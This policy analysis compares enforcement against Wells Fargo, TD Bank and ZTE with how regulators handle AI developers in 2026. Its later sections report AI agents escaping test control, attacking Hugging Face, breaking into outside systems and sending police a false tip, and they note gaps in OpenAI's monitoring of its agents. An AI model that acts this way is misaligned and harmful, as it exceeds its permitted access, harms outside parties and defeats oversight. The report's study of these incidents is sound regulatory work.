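| Boeing door plug, January 2024 | Non-prosecution agreement | Justice Department and Boeing | Almost 17 months |

PG&E and the FAA could act within weeks because they already controlled the activity and did not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Prosecutors and the FTC had to investigate and negotiate first, and the dangerous work could continue in the meantime. Alsup could change the terms of probation within months, but he hesitated to order power cuts against the advice of PG&E, which ran the network.

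It also mattered who could lift a restriction. PG&E set its own rules for the shutoffs and loosened them after customers complained, and the Zogg Fire followed. Boeing had customers waiting for aircraft and just as much reason to hurry, but it could not build more than 38 a month until the FAA agreed.

Both fast responses followed highly visible accidents. Facebook's failure caused no visible damage, and its official assessor reported that all was well, so regulators took little action until a former Cambridge Analytica employee spoke to the press.

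## Do limits on growth and personal liability change more?

The FAA's limit on 737 output gave Boeing a reason to satisfy its regulator, which its fine had not done. American bank regulators similarly capped total assets at Wells Fargo in 2018 and TD Bank in 2024. In 2018 the US government also stopped the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from buying American components. Wells Fargo, TD Bank and ZTE all changed a good deal, though at very different speeds. There is less evidence on measures against individual managers, because authorities seldom use them against senior people.

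### Wells Fargo: seven years under a cap

Wells Fargo employees, under pressure from sales quotas, opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. Authorities fined the bank $185 million in September 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in total assets, its size at the end of 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans. The Federal Reserve explained in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) that the bank had pursued growth without managing its main risks, and that serious problems had not reached its board.

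The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) applied the cap to Wells Fargo's average assets over two quarters, so a brief rise above the limit did not count as a breach. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to write separate plans for better board oversight and for managing risk, get both approved, carry them out and pass a review by outside experts. A second outside review would test whether the improvements lasted, but the cap could be lifted before that review was complete.

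The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first review, and Wells Fargo (2018) said it was confident of meeting the requirements. The cap stayed in place until 3 June 2025, more than seven years after the order.

Bloomberg News put the lost profit at about $4 billion by August 2020. The total by 2025 was probably several times higher, because rivals kept growing. Bank of America's assets grew by about 43% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. If Wells Fargo had matched that, it would have had roughly $840 billion more in assets. It earned about 1% on its assets in 2025, and at that rate the extra profit would have reached about $8.4 billion a year by the end of the period. If the gap had opened steadily, the total over the seven years would have been about $29 billion.

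That figure is probably too high, because a bank in the middle of a scandal might not have kept up with a rival, and the extra assets might have earned less than the existing ones. But even a third of it would be nearly twice what the bank paid in penalties and compensation over the accounts. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* puts that total at about $5 billion.

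Wells Fargo replaced four directors in 2018, although the order did not require this, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*. Its chief executive, Tim Sloan, left in March 2019, and an outsider, Charlie Scharf, replaced him that October. The bank says it added about 10,000 people in risk and control jobs and eventually spent $2.5 billion a year more on this work than in 2018. The board paid Scharf $40 million for 2025, partly because the bank had been released from the order. The restriction had therefore become part of how the bank judged its chief executive. A one-time fine paid by shareholders rarely has this effect.

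It is harder to explain why Wells Fargo took so long. A company should hurry when a restriction costs it more each month than the repairs, and the bank was losing billions of dollars a year. Poor early management seems to be one reason for the delay. A House committee investigation reported in March 2020 that the bank had sent regulators plans they found inadequate and that its directors had not pressed managers hard enough. Another reason is that a bank with more than 200,000 employees cannot rebuild its controls quickly, however strong its motive.

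The cap's long duration does not by itself show that it failed. A regulator that could only fine the bank would have had to discover each missed deadline and open a new case, whereas the Federal Reserve could leave the cap in place. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap after reviewing the outside assessments and carrying out its own (Federal Reserve, 2025). It ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026, after repairs that had taken "nearly a decade" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

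### Money-laundering controls under the cap

In September 2024, more than six years into the cap, the OCC and Wells Fargo signed a formal agreement over the bank's weak money-laundering controls. The OCC's *Agreement by and between Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2024) cites violations of seven regulations, including rules on internal controls, suspicious activity reports, customer identity checks and reports of large cash transactions. The bank had 120 days to propose a plan, and its internal audit department had to check progress every quarter.

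Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Drops as US Seeks Fixes to Money-Laundering Controls* (2024) noted that the agreement did not mention a fine. Wells Fargo's shares still fell by as much as 6.5% that day, perhaps because investors feared the cap would last longer.

The cap had not made the whole bank compliant. The 2018 order required a programme to manage compliance risk across the company, which in principle included money laundering, but its conditions concerned the board and general risk management. Managers had the strongest reason to fix the problems that kept the cap in place. Some of the weaknesses may also have predated the cap and come to light through close supervision. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap nine months after the agreement, which was still open in March 2026.

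While the cap was in place, regulators also penalised the bank for other conduct. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made it pay $3.7 billion, including $2 billion in compensation, for mishandling car loans, mortgages and bank accounts. A letter to the Federal Reserve from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists a $35 million fine by the Securities and Exchange Commission over the treatment of investment clients. Much of the conduct began before 2018, so these cases are weak evidence that the bank was still committing new violations.

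### TD Bank: a small fine, then a large one with a cap

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, broke anti-money-laundering rules again after being penalised for the same kind of violation. In 2013 FinCEN and the OCC each announced a $37.5 million penalty against the bank for failing to report suspicious transactions by Scott Rothstein, a Florida lawyer who ran a $1.2 billion Ponzi scheme. The two penalties overlapped, so the bank paid $52.5 million in all, including $15 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Global News' *TD fined US$52.5 million for Ponzi-related failures*.

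Between 2018 and 2023, the bank processed more than $300 million for another Ponzi scheme. FinCEN found that the bank began reporting the activity only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and at first reported only about 1% of the suspicious transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which reprints the Justice Department's announcement. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts between 2019 and 2023.

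The cause was a budget rule that senior executives enforced and called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. FinCEN found that the bank knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on these controls than similar banks did. The two people in charge of its money-laundering controls listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. This fits Coffee's argument that a manager can have good reasons to do what is bad for the company.

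In October 2024 TD Bank became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. Four authorities announced penalties that add up to about $3.76 billion, but they credited some payments against others (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The total after credits was $3.09 billion, according to Banking Dive, more than the main US bank's 2023 net income of about $2.3 billion. The bank also accepted five years of probation, a three-year monitorship for the Justice Department and a four-year monitorship for FinCEN. FinCEN ordered an independent review of which employees had taken part in the failures or kept quiet about them.

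The OCC added a growth restriction. According to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024), it contained several features that the Wells Fargo cap lacked:

- The bank's total assets could not exceed their level on 30 September 2024, about $434 billion, while the order lasted.
- If the bank missed its approved deadlines, the OCC could make it shrink by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year.
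- It needed the OCC's agreement to open a branch, enter a new market or, until its procedures improved, add any product.
- Before paying a dividend or buying back shares, its directors had to justify to the OCC how much they were spending on repairs.

Radical Compliance's *Feds Hammer TD on AML Failures* (2024) argued that a growth restriction focuses a board's attention better than any other single punishment. The dividend rule may matter almost as much, since it makes directors justify the repair budget before they can pay shareholders.

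TD's cap limited its total assets but did not stop it from swapping less profitable assets for more profitable ones. *TD US to sell up to $50bn of securities* reported that the bank planned to sell low-yield investments and cut its US assets by roughly 10%, which would leave space for new loans. One analyst quoted in Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *TD Bank hit with US$3bn fine and asset cap* thought the cap might not be a "deal breaker" for this reason.

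### What TD had done by December 2026

TD spent US$561 million repairing its American anti-money-laundering controls in 2026 and expected to spend US$350 million to US$400 million in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). Raymond Chun, the group's chief executive, expected the bank to finish management's planned repairs in 2027. The bank was already shifting towards testing whether the repairs worked and would last.

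TD's profit for the fourth quarter of 2026 was C$4.20 billion, 28% more than a year earlier, and it raised its dividend (BNN Bloomberg, *TD raises dividend, reports $4.20B Q4 profit*, 2026). In August, *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) described rapid profit growth in the American business. The group plans to open 100 new American branches by the end of 2028 if regulators approve. The bank may still have changed in response to the penalty, since Wells Fargo also stayed profitable under its cap while it hired thousands of risk staff.

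The group also beat its target for cost savings by almost 90%, partly by using fewer outside suppliers. A bank that got into trouble by holding down compliance costs may do so again once the cap and monitors are gone. But a lower repair budget in 2027 could equally mean that the expensive work of building new systems is over. Outsiders cannot tell from spending figures which explanation is right, and the monitors' reports are not public.

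It is also unclear how much the cap contributed. TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, while authorities were still investigating and before it knew the final terms. The threat of punishment had already led the bank to act, as one would expect under the deterrence view. But the bank had known about the weaknesses for years, and internal auditors and regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring, so the investigation prompted action that ordinary supervision and an earlier $52.5 million settlement had not.

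### ZTE: a ban that stopped the company

ZTE makes telecoms equipment and phones, and in 2018 many of its products depended on American chips and software. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to selling American technology to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million, with another $300 million suspended. It also promised to discipline 35 employees involved in the scheme. The US Commerce Department found that ZTE had instead paid most of them full bonuses and lied about it. On 16 April 2018 the department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

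ZTE announced on 9 May that its main business had stopped, 23 days after the ban. This was much faster than any fine or monitor had taken effect in the bank cases. The ban worked quickly because the government controlled supplies that ZTE could not replace and could act through its suppliers, which had good reason to obey.

The ban lasted 88 days. President Trump wrote on Twitter on 13 May that too many jobs in China had been lost, and asked the Commerce Department to help get ZTE back into business. Under a settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its entire board and senior leadership, and paid for a team of compliance specialists, chosen by the department, to work inside the company for ten years. The department could impose a new ten-year ban if ZTE committed another breach. The department lifted the original ban on 13 July. The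 US Senate had voted to restore it, but the final law dropped that provision.

ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018. The ban led the company to replace its leadership within weeks, which the earlier $892 million penalty had not done. It is less certain that ZTE's conduct improved as much. The judge in the criminal case extended its monitor's term by two years because of the false statements. In March 2022 he found that ZTE had also violated its probation through a visa fraud scheme, but he imposed no further penalty and let the probation end.

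| Company | Restriction | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Total assets of no more than $1.95 trillion | 7 years 4 months | The regulator accepted the repairs after an outside review |
| TD Bank | US assets of no more than about $434 billion | Imposed in October 2024 for the duration of the order | The OCC must first end its order |
| ZTE | No American components | 88 days | A negotiated settlement |

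### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Britain has gone furthest in making individual bankers answer for failures in their own areas. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame because responsibility was so widely shared. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, each top manager needs a regulator's approval and has a document listing his or her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.

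Naming a responsible person in advance addresses the problem that knowledge in a large organisation is spread across many people. A prosecutor no longer has to work out who was in charge of, say, transaction monitoring at a bank.

In a December 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms described clearer responsibilities and more careful records of decisions. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator and had an interest in appearing reformed. Better records might also protect managers more than customers. The survey had no comparison group. Researchers could have created one because the regime did not reach insurers until December 2018 or most other financial firms until December 2019. Comparing misconduct in each sector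 before and after those dates would be a better test.

Regulators have rarely used the regime against bankers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer at TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked many customers out of their accounts. TSB itself had paid £48.65 million. A few cases in seven years could mean either that the regime works mostly by making managers careful or that managers have little reason to fear it. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to simplify the regime and halve the burden on firms.

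### Pay clawbacks

Since 2015, British banks have had to be able to claw back bonuses for seven years after awarding them. In the United States, listed companies have needed a clawback policy since late 2023, but it covers only pay that executives received because of errors in the accounts. A bank that neglected its money-laundering controls but reported its profits correctly would not have to claw back any pay under this rule.

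Boards can choose to go further. TD's board cut the 2024 pay of 41 executives by about C$30 million in total, and Bharat Masrani, the chief executive during most of the failures, accepted responsibility and stepped down. The cut was around 1% of what the bank paid in penalties, but it probably matters more to the executives than that comparison suggests, because it came out of their own pay.

The best evidence on clawbacks comes from accounting. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that American companies which had voluntarily adopted clawbacks later corrected their accounts less often. In 2015 they found that managers at such companies had turned to other ways of meeting profit targets, such as cutting research spending. Managers respond to a threat to their own pay, but they may do so by shifting the problem to areas the policy does not cover. A clawback tied to missed safety tests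 could similarly lead managers to schedule fewer tests.

### How seldom senior people are charged

Garrett counted 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of the cases. Most of those charged were not top executives.

TD followed this pattern. A former employee in New York was sentenced to 46 months in prison for his part in a $474 million laundering scheme (McClallen, 2026, *Former TD Bank Employee Sentenced to 46 Months*). In July, Ni (2026) reported in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* that two former mid-level employees had received prison sentences over a scheme involving nearly half a billion dollars. In October, a former employee of a Florida branch pleaded guilty to laundering about $4.8 million for Colombian criminals in return for small bribes (Appel, 2026, *Former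 Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*). But none of the four settlements identified the executives behind the budget policy, as Rusch pointed out in *TD Bank Pleads Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and Money Laundering Conspiracy*.

Executives who underfund controls are harder to prosecute than branch staff who take bribes to open accounts, which is an obvious crime. Keeping a budget flat is a business decision, so prosecutors would have to prove that the executive meant to break the law. The sentences therefore deter branch staff from taking bribes but do little to deter executives from underfunding the controls that would have caught the bribery.

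Wells Fargo's executives faced heavier personal penalties than most. In 2020 the OCC banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive, from banking, and he paid $17.5 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation in 2023. OFIA (2022), the office whose judges hear bank regulators' cases, found that another executive, Claudia Russ Anderson, had restricted the information that reached the board and federal regulators. The OCC sought $18.5 million from her and two former audit executives, but settled all three cases in 2025 for $150,000 in total, less than 1% of that sum.

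These cases are a poor test of personal liability. Its supporters predict that managers would behave differently if they expected to pay or go to prison, but few senior managers have had reason to expect either.

### Hard cases, bystanders and politics

Regulators tend to restrict companies that have already failed to respond to milder measures. Michael Hsu, the acting head of the OCC until early 2025, said the agency would consider restrictions when a bank knew about its weaknesses and did not fix them on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*. Comparing capped banks with banks that were only fined would therefore be misleading, as is comparing fined banks with unfined ones, and two large capped banks are too few to correct for this statistically. The strongest evidence for caps is that, at each bank, smaller penalties and private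 criticism came first and major repairs came later.

Caps also affect customers who did nothing wrong. During the pandemic in 2020, Wells Fargo had to limit deposits from large companies to stay under its cap. That April the Federal Reserve stopped counting emergency loans to small businesses toward the cap so that the bank could make more of them, on condition that the bank gave up the profits. This was a sensible fix, and it was possible because a regulator can adjust an asset cap. The ban on ZTE was harder to soften. Mobile operators in Africa and elsewhere depended on the company to maintain their networks, and Australia's Telstra stopped selling its phones. American suppliers also lost a large customer.

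The more a restriction hurts, the more people want it lifted. The Chinese government backed ZTE during trade negotiations, and the company's ban ended in under three months. After President Trump returned to office in 2025, regulators ended seven enforcement actions against Wells Fargo in less than five months, and they lifted its growth cap the same year. The timing suggests that a change in regulators' attitudes helped. But the bank had also done years of work by then, and Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor appointed by President Biden, agreed that it had improved noticeably but said it had more to do.

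The two restrictions also differed in how they could end. The Federal Reserve set out what Wells Fargo had to do and required an outside review, and the cap stayed in place through two changes of president until the bank met the conditions. The ZTE ban had a fixed term of seven years and no stated conditions for ending it early, so its length depended on what the US and Chinese governments could agree.

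## How AI developers differ from banks, and how they have responded to regulators so far

The restrictions on Wells Fargo, TD Bank and ZTE cost those companies more the longer they lasted. The AI laws rely mainly on fines, and a large developer could pay some of them with a few minutes' revenue. Developers also differ from banks in ways that make fines even less effective, though a few differences help regulators. So far, fines have played almost no part in changing AI products. Authorities have had more success by blocking a product or threatening to.

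### The maximum fines against revenue

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was more than the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of the year and 12 times its revenue in the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue averaged about $185 million a day.

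| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needed to earn it in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3% of a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2025 | $168 million | 22 hours |
| EU, 3% of a year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | $2 billion | 11 days |

A fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals about 11 days of that year's revenue. The EU bases its cap on the previous year's turnover, however, so the cap covers fewer days of current revenue when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that pace would give a cap of about $168 million, which is less than one day of its later revenue.

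Slow enforcement partly offsets this. In EU competition cases, the cap on a fine depends on revenue in the year before the decision. If the same reading applies here, the cap on a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. Anthropic's 2026 revenue had already passed $33 billion by the end of September, so its cap would be at least $1 billion.

Comparing a fine with revenue also understates its effect on a company with thin margins. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and a $1 billion fine would have almost tripled it. But investors have been willing to fund far larger losses. The same company filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing.

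### What a lead is worth

A bank keeps most of its customers while it spends two years replacing its monitoring software. If an AI developer spends two extra months on safety tests, a rival may release a better model in that time, and customers can switch developers much more easily than they can move a bank account.

If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each day of delay would cost the company about $18.5 million in revenue. If it skipped some tests to release the model sooner, California's $1 million penalty would offset the revenue from about 80 minutes of earlier release. A $1 billion fine would offset 54 days, but only if the company were certain to pay it. If authorities caught one such shortcut in five, the expected fine would offset 11 days.

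The 10% is an assumption, and the real gain could be much larger, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. Lawyers at the California Attorney General's Office made the pressure to develop quickly part of their case against OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and speed ahead of safety. They have not yet proved this in court.

### What regulators of banks have that regulators of AI lack

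Banks must hold capital against losses, including losses from legal penalties. No comparable rule makes AI developers set money aside for harm to outsiders, even though a severe accident could cost more than the whole company is worth. Coffee's deterrence trap implies that raising a fine beyond the company's worth adds no further deterrence.

American bank examiners also work from a shared manual that sets out how to test an AML programme, whereas an AI developer largely writes its own rules and may disagree with outsiders about what they mean. In February 2026 OpenAI rejected an accusation that it had broken its safety framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). A regulator will find it hard to show that a developer has broken an ambiguous promise. The developer could write more precisely, but that would increase its legal risk under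 a law that punishes departures from the framework.

AI regulators also depend more than bank regulators on what companies tell them about themselves. A bank files reports about its customers, and examiners can compare them with payment records the bank must keep by law. An AI developer reports on its own tests and mistakes, and American officials have no standing right to check those reports.

The greatest difference may be that a bank needs a charter to operate, while a developer needs no permission to train a model or, in most places, to release one. A bank in the United States can lose its charter if it is convicted of money laundering, although TD Bank kept its charter after pleading guilty. For developers, the closest equivalent to losing a charter is the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market.

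OpenAI did once need a state official's approval. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Politico report, says that Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement on security, which included a requirement that an internal committee review the safety of each model. Bonta had leverage while OpenAI was waiting for his approval. The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

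### What makes developers easier to regulate

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, while American authorities oversee thousands of banks. A small team of officials could know each developer well, and every developer would notice a fine on any of the others. Shimshack and Ward found that paper mills improved their conduct almost as much after a neighbour was fined as after being fined themselves.

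Employees of AI companies also speak out about the risks. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to slow automated AI development. Few bank employees have publicly asked governments to slow their industry down. So far, though, the warnings have mostly been about the general danger, and a regulator needs evidence of particular violations. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for such evidence, and separate channels for complaints from the public and for companies that build on a developer's model, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

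Some industry leaders have asked for stricter rules. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging an international slowdown. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain.

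A company risks little by publicly asking for regulation, and new rules might burden its smaller rivals more. Altman made his appeal on the same day that Forlini reported an accusation that OpenAI was breaking California's existing law. But a company that has publicly asked for evaluators will find it awkward to resist them later.

### Italy's order and Italy's fine

Italy has used both a ban and a fine against OpenAI over much of the same conduct. On 20 March 2023 a fault in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the service became unavailable in Italy.

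The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), published on 12 April, set out the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month OpenAI had to publish a clear notice about how it used data, stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and let people object to that use. People could also demand that it correct or delete false information about them. New users in Italy had to declare that they were adults.

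ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the regulator's deadline, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). The service had been unavailable there for 29 days. OpenAI had added explanations of how it handled data, a setting to keep conversations out of training, and age checks. The news organisation DW found the new privacy options in Germany as well, so one country's order had changed the product elsewhere.

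The fine took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the original ban.

The Court of Rome annulled the order against OpenAI by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, but on 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court considered only the first of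 OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. Regulators in other countries had already sent their files there.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because the conduct took place before OpenAI had any establishment in Ireland. On their reading, a foreign developer could launch across Europe, wait for investigations, and then open a subsidiary to defeat every unfinished case. When PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, described the ruling in June, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

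The AI Act avoids this dispute because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but its fines could still be annulled on other grounds. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon. The court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault. The Commission must also show intent or negligence to impose a fine under the AI Act. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018.

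According to the Garante, OpenAI did not do everything it had been asked to do, even under the ban. It was supposed to run an information campaign by 15 May 2023, after the service had returned, and the Garante later listed its failure to do so among the violations behind the fine. No court has ruled on that allegation. If it is correct, OpenAI met the conditions for restoring the service in Italy but neglected one that fell due after the ban was lifted. The ban also differed from the fine in that it required new notices and settings, which a software company can add in weeks, whereas the fine was meant to punish the launch itself.

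Irish regulators have also obtained changes without fining anyone. In June 2024, they persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Meta resumed nearly a year later with clearer notices, easier ways to object and filters on the model's output.

### Grok

In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

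The more serious dispute began in the first days of 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real adults and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission and Bonta's office also began inquiries that month. X limited the image feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia let the service return within weeks.

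X made its first change before Ofcom formally opened its case, and public anger, the two blocks and the prospect of several investigations all came within about a fortnight, so the change cannot be attributed to any single regulator. But X clearly acted before it knew the size of any fine. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the investigation in October, nine months after it began.

The October update also covered how X handles posts that users report as hate or terrorist content, a subject on which X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports. X was responding faster, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively it removed illegal material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Speed is easy to report, and a company can improve it without making better decisions, just as PG&E met its targets for miles of line cleared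 while doing the work in the wrong places.

Ofcom thinks its powers are too slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, asked for the power to order urgent changes without first going to court. At present Ofcom needs almost as much evidence for an interim court order as for a final one. It also struggles to collect fines from foreign websites with no assets in Britain, and it cannot have a site blocked merely for refusing to pay. The largest American developers have British offices, so the difficulty of collecting fines applies mainly to smaller foreign firms, including any that release models for others to download.

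### The complaints under SB 53

The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI are a test of whether California will enforce SB 53. The group's February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived users or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when a model could also work independently for long periods.

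The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. Anyone can check this in the safety reports released with the models.

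OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra at the highest level for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no category for loss of control. Three violations at the maximum penalty would cost OpenAI $3 million.

By 5 December 2026, neither complaint had led to a public case under SB 53, and the fine may be too small to justify bringing one. Under the unfair-competition law that Bonta used against OpenAI in November, a prosecutor who proves 400 violations can collect the same amount as SB 53's maximum for one violation.

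Florida also used general consumer law when it sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, called the case the first by a US state against the company (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). He accuses OpenAI of concealing the risks of ChatGPT, including to children, and names Altman personally as a defendant. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026), so 100,000 proven violations could cost up to $1 billion. Courts may never accept that many violations, but the risk is harder for a company to dismiss than a capped fine.

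Among these cases, the only recent European privacy fine on a chatbot company is much smaller. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, €158,000 for weak privacy notices and poor protection of minors (Radiocor's *AI*).

### How authorities learned of the 2026 test incidents

In 2026, AI models repeatedly got into real computer systems while developers were testing them. The worst known case, the attack on Hugging Face in July, lasted about two and a half days. According to Bonta's complaint, hundreds of agents (AI programs that act on their own) worked together in the attack. OpenAI says it learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

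Public officials found out even later. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In August, Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states that demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware for its account of what had happened. Alabama subpoenaed the company later that month, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

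| Incident | How authorities learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI's public statement and press reports |
| OpenAI loses control of agents in testing more than 80 times | OpenAI told Bonta's office during his investigation |
| Claude models break into outside systems in four cybersecurity tests | Anthropic published its findings between July and September |
| A Claude model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | Anthropic reported it about two months later |

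Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had been told they were in a simulation, although a mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their own models. Police in Philadelphia had filed a false tip as spam, and they called the delay in telling them unacceptable. UK government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude, so officials who test models themselves can sometimes notice a problem without waiting for the developer.

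The number of incidents, more than 80, affects how large a fine must be to deter. Bonta's lawyers describe only a few of OpenAI's other incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and an attack on OpenAI's own systems. They say the company refused to give details of the rest and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. If outsiders would have noticed ten of the 80 on their own, the chance of detection was about one in eight, and a fine would have to be about eight times the gain to deter.

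SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. A developer that discloses such an incident anyway risks subpoenas and lawsuits that it might have avoided by staying silent. Bonta's case could make other developers more careful with their tests, but also more guarded about what they publish. Authorities could reduce that second effect by treating prompt disclosure leniently, as the Justice Department does with companies that report their own bribery.

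### Changes without a penalty

Developers have changed some practices without being fined. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding more cases in which Claude had acted on real websites. That month the evaluation group METR described weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. Two researchers had tested the system for three weeks with deep access and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Both changes followed embarrassing incidents and cost less than delaying a model would have.

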